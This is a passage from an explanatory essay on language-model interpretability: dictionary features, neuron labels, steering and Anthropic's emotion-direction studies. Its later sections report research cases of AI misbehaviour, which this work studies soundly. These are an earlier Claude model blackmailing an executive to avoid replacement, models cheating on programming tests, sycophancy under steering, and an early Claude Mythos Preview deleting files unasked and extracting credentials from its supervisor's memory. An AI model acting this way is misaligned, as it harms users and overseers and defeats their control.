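In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and Bricken's group had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model. But researchers mostly want to label features in large models, where the gap was narrower.

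A likely explanation is that text is sparse before a model processes it. Most words are rare, and a random network preserves enough of the differences between them for an autoencoder to separate them. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to label and gets an excellent score, even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest passages, the spread is the entropy

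$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we'd expect if later features respond to ideas that can be expressed in many different words. In the random models, it stayed low. Entropy therefore showed a difference between the trained and random models that the label scores had not. It can't replace the label score, though, because meaningless features can also have high entropy, as those in the control did.

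These results show that a high average score is not evidence that a dictionary has found what a model learned. They don't show that any particular feature is an artefact, and Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to descriptions of the bridge in Greek and Chinese and to photographs of it. We would not expect a random network to give these inputs similar activations, so this feature has passed a test that a random network's features should fail, but most features have never been tested this way.

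### Dictionaries that are partly random

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues reported such experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). They began with artificial data for which they knew the true features, which were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of these directions, with varying strengths. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries at a time, and counted how many of the true directions appeared in each dictionary.

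| Type of autoencoder | True features found when all are equally common | True features found when some are much more common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The right-hand column is more realistic, because some concepts are far more common in text than others. Each of the four types accounted for about 71% of the variance in these data, which many researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction, but three of them missed more than 90% of the true features. They could still account for that much variance because the few features they found were the most common ones. Under the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all appearances.

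TopK found nearly every feature in the easier test, so the failure is not inevitable. The arrangement of features in real models may also make them easier to recover than random directions. But if real dictionaries are as biased toward common features as these were, they will do worst on rare concepts, which probably include the signs of deception someone might look for in a chatbot.

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary 73,728-entry dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B with three kinds of dictionary whose training was restricted. In the first, each entry kept its random starting direction. In the second, the direction could move only a limited distance from its starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed in advance which inputs would activate each feature.

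| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well edits change one fact and leave others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results were similar for other sparsity levels and for a larger model, Llama 3 8B. If a partly random dictionary scores 0.87 on interpretability, we can't conclude from an ordinary dictionary's score of 0.90 that it has found the model's own features.

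But in two of the three versions of the partly random dictionaries, the encoder could still learn freely. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is what a label describes. A feature could therefore learn to respond to legal clauses even though its direction in the dictionary was random, so it is not very surprising that people or language models can label it.

The version with limited movement had even more freedom. The researchers kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. An entry could therefore learn a lot while staying "near" its random start.

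Korznikov and colleagues chose this version because they had noticed that ordinary dictionaries behave similarly. During normal training, the loss falls quickly and then levels off, while the directions stay near their starting points. This suggests that an entry's final direction depends partly on its random starting point, which would worry anyone who thinks the entries are units of the model.

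### Whether separate dictionaries agree

If so, training runs with different random starting values should produce different features. Korznikov and colleagues list this sensitivity among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, and Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured it in 2025. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting values. About 30% of the features were shared across runs. Runs of the older autoencoders, which use the ReLU function and sparsity penalty described earlier, shared more of their features than runs of the newer TopK type, which had done best on the artificial data.

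The face area does much better on this test, since Kanwisher and Gauthier find it in the same place even though they disagree about what it does. If a second scan of the same volunteer found only three of the ten regions from the first scan, neuroscientists would try to fix the scanner before arguing about what the other seven did.

Even the number of features depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, since a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

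Dictionaries may match more closely in groups of features than in single ones. Gerasimov and colleagues reported in 2026 that certain subspaces recur from one dictionary to another even when the single features do not. A subspace, such as a plane, is the set of all directions that can be made by combining a few given ones. Two people can describe the same positions on a map using different directions, one with north and east and the other with northeast and northwest. Two dictionaries could similarly cover the same subspace of a model's activity with different features.

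If this is the usual pattern, the subspace is more plausibly part of the model than any single feature in it. A label such as "legal clauses" might fairly describe the whole subspace, while narrower labels for individual features would depend on how one training run happened to divide it. Researchers would then have to label groups of features, which is harder because they can't simply rank passages by a single number.

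Finding the same feature in several dictionaries doesn't prove that it is one of the model's own categories either. In the example of the coloured shapes, the loss favours "red circle" and "blue square" in every run, so independent dictionaries could all learn the same wrong list. But a feature that appears in only one dictionary out of ten is a poor candidate, however well its label scores. Developers who want to rely on a feature could at least retrain the dictionary a few times and check whether the feature reappears.

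### The model's own neurons

Researchers can avoid these problems by labelling neurons, which are part of the model whether or not anyone studies them. The model applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron's value separately, which distinguishes neurons from other directions. Two people examining the same model will always find the same neurons, and there is no reconstruction error. Most researchers turned to dictionaries only because neurons seemed to have too many unrelated meanings.

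Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this was a mistake he had helped to make. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car detector's signal across unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the model was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

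Another standard example was a neuron in the same model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. This explanation needs its own test, because almost any two things have something in common. Price and Friston's "sensorimotor integration", for example, covered every task in the scanner but was not very informative. If Cammarata is right, the neuron should respond to V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars.

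He also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activity, and he studied each separately, calling it a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand another 2–4%. Cammarata also started the 2023 OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, where only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable even by the most generous measure.

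Cammarata thinks many neurons seemed confusing because they had developed in stages. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. He warns that the 90% figure is rough and depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

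Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

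#### Goodfire's measurements

These reactions came before Goodfire published detailed measurements on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they first silenced the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

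The researchers then traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, and grouped the cases in which the neuron plays the same role. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways.

- A judge with only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
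- When the researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Using the description, a language model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, and a description that is too broad could still pass it, because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a given neuron. The second test is more demanding than the usual label score because it measures whether the description captures what matters for the model's predictions, but it covers only strong activity. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the descriptions fit strong activity much better than weak activity, though Tigges and colleagues have some evidence that weak activity matters less.

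Neurons need a null baseline as much as dictionary features do, and Tigges and colleagues include a set of random directions for comparison. If random combinations of neurons had equally few roles and equally accurate descriptions, the results would show that the agents are good at describing things, but not that neurons are the right units.

#### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The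 number also rose with size in the other three model families that don't use a mixture of experts.

The Golden Gate dictionary had fewer than 300 active features per token in the one layer it covered. The 286,000 neurons are spread over 62 layers, but that is still about 4,600 per layer. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the dictionary missed up to 35% of the variance, but it shows that researchers must choose between a short list of features that may not belong to the model and a list of neurons that certainly belong to it but are too numerous for anyone to read.

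inneratom-ai also questions how sparse Goodfire's model is. Its layers have a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left this expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. With all the neurons ranked together, it needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity seemed to come from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

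It is also unclear how far the results apply to the leading companies' models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody outside those companies knows how their models are built. The blogger thinks at least some of the methods should transfer.

#### Looking at what neurons contribute

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic on 23 November, adds support for using neurons to interpret models. Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something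 related to the fact. A single neuron may therefore be easy to understand without being where the model stores a particular fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text. The selected neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a neuron can be a real part of the model and have a reasonable label, but still detect harmful text less reliably than a classifier trained to do it.

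One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in a question about a password-cracking program and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). The inputs alone suggest a typical neuron with two unrelated meanings, and an automated label written from the passages that activate it does not mention John.

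## Does a label say what the feature does?

A label for the "John" neuron that mentioned passwords and the Gospels would correctly describe the neuron's inputs but omit its effect on the output. Researchers can check a label against both, and it can easily pass one check and fail the other. They can check the inputs by looking for text on which the feature is active or inactive contrary to the label, and the effect on the output by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes as the label suggests.

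### Labels that fail on new text

In their 2021 BERT study, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a direction's apparent meaning changed with the choice of text. Any one collection of text covers only a narrow range of sentences. In a collection of film reviews, for instance, a direction that responds to exclamation marks could look as if it responded to enthusiasm. The 2023 tests of the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons, such as "days of the week", found similar failures.

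Researchers hoped that dictionary features would be cleaner. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested this on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using a public, ready-made dictionary of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They first repeated Anthropic's best-known results on a small scale, with a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and weak or inactive on sentences about other things. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Some more abstract labels, including one for regret and mourning, also fit their features.

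Other labels did not.

| Label | What the feature responded to |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Whatever follows "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
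| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | More than 96% of all tokens |

When the researchers weakened the "coff" feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's effect was therefore consistent with its inputs, and only the label was wrong. People write about coffee far more often than about coffins, so a list of the passages that activate the feature most strongly could easily be all about coffee.

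Labels were also a poor guide to how features differed. One layer had five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how all five features responded. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists, compared with an average of one by guessing. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and had different effects.

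These are selected examples, and Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. We can't tell from them whether 5% or 50% of labels are wrong. But the failures were easy to find, and we can't tell a bad label from a good one by its wording, so anyone who wants to rely on a label has to test it.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

The encoder's weights determine which inputs activate a dictionary feature, but strengthening the feature adds its direction to the model's activations. Training connects the weights and the direction, because the direction has to help rebuild the activations on which the feature is active, but one phrase may not describe both. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as a set of probes without known labels, and represents features only by their directions, because the encoder's weights may reflect things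 other than the signal of interest. It argues that these directions can steer a model better than simple baselines. If so, a feature can be useful for steering even when nobody has an accurate phrase for it.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Strengthening it, however, makes the model more likely to write about war. Together these facts suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a connection that a label based on only the inputs or only the outputs would miss.

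They compared the usual labels, based on activating passages, with labels based on the output. The cheaper of their two output methods needs no text at all. It calculates

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

Here $v_f$ is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The largest numbers in $w$ belong to the tokens the feature promotes most directly. In the other method, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model processed 32 random passages and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. In both methods, a language model then wrote a label from the list of tokens.

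The researchers tested every label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated three sets of texts, one while strengthening the labeled feature and the other two while strengthening two randomly chosen features. A judge who saw only the label and the texts then had to pick the set that came from the labeled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

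Each kind of label did better on its own test. In the output test on one set of dictionary features from Gemma 2, the judge picked the right text 49% of the time with the usual labels, and 57% and 55% of the time with the two output-based kinds. On neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, the usual labels passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the output-based kinds. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best labels on both tests.

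Both tests are lenient. The label "references to coffee" would probably pass the input test for the "coff" feature, because five sentences about coffee would activate it and five neutral sentences would be unlikely to mention a coffin. In the output test, the rival texts came from random features, which usually concern something quite different, yet about half of the usual labels for those Gemma features still failed. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the 2023 study of neurons similarly found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts named in their labels. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes the problem as a label that names "an activation regime rather than a causal axis".

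A feature's effect can also depend on how much someone strengthens it. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened a tennis feature slightly, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It changed to tennis only at twice that strength. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at strengths 6 and 8. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, but never to a pigeon.

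They conclude that steering is fragile, but the tennis result is weak evidence for this because they show only one completion at each strength. The feature may have made "tennis" more likely both times, while a small disturbance switched the model from one common answer to another. Measuring the probability of "tennis" at each strength would show whether this happened. The pigeon result is harder to explain this way, since the model gave the same answer at three strengths.

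Ronge and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on what a feature represents and more on how reliably they can predict the effects of changing it. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve a drug because of its effects on patients, even if nobody fully understands how it works. Anthropic's study of emotions is the most extensive attempt so far to connect everyday psychological words with the effects of changing features.

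### Directions for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (April 2026) began their study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, with a list of 171 everyday emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". Like Gall, they chose the words before looking for anything that corresponded to them.

For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. In every story a character felt the emotion, but the instructions forbade using the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers then ran the 1,200 stories for each emotion back through the model and averaged its activations, starting at the 50th token of each story, where the emotion should have become apparent. If $\bar{a}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the direction for that emotion is

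$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar{a}_j$$

This compares one emotion with the average of all of them, like a contrast in brain imaging. Without the subtraction, every direction would mostly reflect what the stories have in common, such as narrative form. The researchers also found the main ways in which the model's activations varied across a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, and removed those components from each direction. Most of their tests used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

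On text from other sources, each direction was most active on passages that expressed its emotion. The direction for "desperate" also raised the scores of tokens such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". In a stricter test, the researchers changed only the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user says they have taken, from safe to life-threatening. As the dose rose, the direction for "afraid" became more active and the one for "calm" less so. In one version the user reports feeling great, and the direction for "terrified" was still more active at the dangerous dose. A direction that responded only to emotional words would not have changed with the dose.

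Sofroniew and colleagues note that the same method could produce directions for many other concepts, including soreness and hunger. Finding a direction for "desperate" is therefore little evidence that desperation is an important category in the model. Hermann, the imaginary Kantian, could have collected stories about the faculty of judgment and found a direction for that too. The case for using the emotion words has to rest on what the directions do.

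#### Preferences

The researchers listed 64 activities, paired each with every other, and asked Claude which of the two it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They turned the 4,032 answers into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then measured how active each emotion's direction was while Claude read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" direction correlated with preference at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" direction at −0.74.

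To find out whether the directions affect preferences, the researchers steered the model on half of the activities and not on the other half. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing an activity half the time, it would then choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". They tested 35 emotions in all. The more strongly an emotion had correlated with preference in the unsteered model, the more adding its direction changed preferences (r = 0.85).

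Gall had no comparable test. The researchers used one kind of observation to predict the result of an intervention, for 35 labels at once, and the prediction could have failed. But the result may not support 35 separate categories, because a model with a single direction for "pleasant" might have produced much the same pattern of preferences. The directions differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. Their positions on this dimension correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness, for the 45 words that both lists include.

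#### Blackmail and cheating

The experiments on misbehaviour give better evidence that the particular words matter. In one test, Claude is an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The released model usually recognizes this as a test and never blackmails the executive, so the researchers used an earlier version. Other experiments gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast, but could pass by using a shortcut that worked only for the kind of list in the tests.

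The table shows how often the model misbehaved in one blackmail scenario and on this programming task. A strength of 0.05 means the researchers added a direction scaled to 5% of the typical size of the model's activations. This is a tenth of the strength they used in the preference test.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
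| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Pleasantness can't explain these results by itself, because adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The researchers also ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each without steering. The versions that produced more blackmail tended to have more "desperate" activity and less "calm" activity before the model wrote anything. Six versions are not many, but this suggests that these directions matter even when no one adds them.

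Some results were unexpected given the labels. Slight steering toward "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering reduced it, apparently because the model became too enraged to plan and told the whole company about the affair. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. In other tests, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered toward "loving" praised the user's "gift".

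#### An emotion without a lasting mood

In everyday use, "desperate" describes a lasting state. A person who receives terrible news stays upset while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers found no such state in Claude. The directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the text Claude is processing or about to write, whoever that emotion belongs to. In the blackmail test, "desperate" was very active when Claude read the executive's plea to keep his affair secret, and became active again when Claude considered its own options.

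The model does represent who feels what. If one friend in a text is calm and another is not, the direction for "calm" becomes active again when the text returns to the calm friend. The researchers also found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. Neither set is specific to Claude, since the researchers found very similar directions when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

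Sofroniew and colleagues then tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or did not express one of 15 emotions. On new dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran the classifier's directions on ordinary documents, the passages with the most activity contained little emotion. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that their methods miss, and the model can also retrieve information about how someone felt from earlier text when it is needed.

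They therefore kept the word "desperate" but changed what it refers to, much as LeDoux kept the amygdala's role in danger but stopped calling it fear. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests monitoring these directions as an early warning of misbehaviour. Someone who still took "desperate" to mean that Claude is desperate would then get a false alarm whenever Claude read a desperate email.

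#### Is "desperate" the right word?

Anthropic defends the vocabulary by arguing that "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern of activity with important effects. That is true, but it would be equally true if the researchers had called the pattern "direction 34". An everyday word is better than a number only if people can use what they know about the word to predict something new. "Desperate" does fairly well by this standard, because most people would expect desperation to make blackmail and cheating more likely.

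A less human label, such as "blocked goal", might fit the "desperate" direction just as well. The direction became more active when Claude failed tests, when it had seven minutes left before losing its powers, and when it noticed in a long programming session that it had used most of its token allowance. In each case, a goal is blocked and options are running out. Researchers could test which label fits better by comparing the direction's response to a trivial task that is impossible to finish with its response to a story about a character in despair who is not trying to achieve anything. If it responded as strongly to the task as to the story, "blocked goal" would be the better label.

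Emotion words may also suggest more than the evidence supports. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not show that the model feels anything. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion and that depend on the model's representation of that emotion.

### Warning features in Claude Mythos Preview

"Calm" reduced blackmail and cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a reason not to make every model calmer. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive steps that nobody had authorized, such as deleting files or overwriting another programmer's work. Anthropic's researchers collected transcripts of such cases, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there while they steered it.

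Steering with directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive steps more common. Directions for frustration and paranoia made them less common, as did directions for a cautious or perfectionist personality. The researchers had not expected the effects of the emotions. They suggest that pleasant emotions make the model act at once, while unpleasant ones make it stop to think and so notice the risk. Without steering, activity for pleasant emotions was also higher, on average, in the steps before a destructive act than in the steps before the model paused to think in similar transcripts.

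The two studies concern different models, words and kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't contradict each other. But someone who knew only the labels would have expected "relaxed" and "calm" to have similar effects. Whether making a model more relaxed helps seems to depend on what it would otherwise have reasoned about.

The system card describes an even less predictable effect for a dictionary feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the necessary credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. The feature was active at several points, most strongly when the model proposed the tools for reading that memory.

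Anthropic reports that changing this feature in either direction reduced the model's search for credentials. If the feature made the model more reckless, or worked as a brake, increasing and decreasing it should have had opposite effects. According to one blog, the model became more aggressive once researchers blocked features of this kind, which would support the idea of a brake, but that is not what Anthropic reports.

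| Change to the feature | Search for credentials | What the model did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened | Less common | Worked on the task by ordinary means, without considering the memory search |
| Strengthened | Less common | Called the task unsafe and refused to continue |

The researchers conclude that such features both represent a forbidden action, which can introduce the idea of it, and carry a negative connotation, which can lead to a refusal. In some other situations, strengthening a feature moderately made the bad behaviour more common, and strengthening it further made the model mostly refuse. As support, they note that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all unpleasant and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity is only about 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical, so this is suggestive at best.

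So the label describes the subject correctly, but a developer can't tell from it whether to strengthen or weaken the feature. Gall would have had the same problem if a large organ of cautiousness sometimes kept a man out of a fight and sometimes made him think of fighting in the first place.

These labels were still useful for finding cases to examine. Anthropic searched transcripts from the model's training for unusually high activity in features related to deception, cheating and similar subjects. The researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the subject or writing fiction, and read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts. In one, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt and shame was active. A label used this way only has to help researchers find transcripts worth reading, so a wrong one wastes some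 of their time.

### Why an effect does not reveal a function

When researchers change one part of a system, the result depends on what that part was doing and on how the rest of the system reacts. In the zebra finches described by Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing a brain region therefore made it look more essential to song than it was.

The birds recovered from the permanent damage, so finches can eventually sing without the region. But their recovery doesn't show what the region does in a healthy bird either, because other circuits may have compensated for its loss.

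Language models can compensate almost immediately for the loss of a component. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the score of the correct next word. When a researcher removes it, later components add 3 extra points. The score falls by only 2 points, so the component seems less than half as important as it was. The size of this compensation varies from one input to another, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction.

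Steering has the opposite risk, because the later layers may be reacting to an activation they rarely or never receive in normal use. The current that made faces look distorted to one epilepsy patient raised a similar doubt. The risk is smaller in the blackmail experiment than in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, because the added vector was small and the unsteered runs showed a similar pattern.

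But even if the intervention were perfectly clean, an increase in blackmail would fit several explanations of what the "desperate" feature does. It might make the model give more weight to escaping the situation. It might cut short the reasoning that usually leads the model to reject blackmail. Or it might only make the model write like a desperate character, which would lead to blackmail because desperate characters in stories often do such things.

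These accounts differ in their other predictions. If the direction cuts reasoning short, the model should also think less before it acts on harmless tasks. If it changes the style of writing, the text should sound desperate before the model misbehaves. The programming task provides evidence against this second account, because with a stronger "desperate" direction the model cheated while its written reasoning remained methodical and showed no obvious emotion. But with a weaker "calm" direction, it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before deciding to cheat. Two directions with the same effect on the rate of cheating may therefore work in different ways.

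A feature's role can also change while its label stays the same. Researchers compared versions of Claude Mythos Preview from different stages of its later training and found that the effects of strengthening individual features often changed between stages. This made it hard for them to explain changes in the model's behaviour by pointing to features that had become more or less active.
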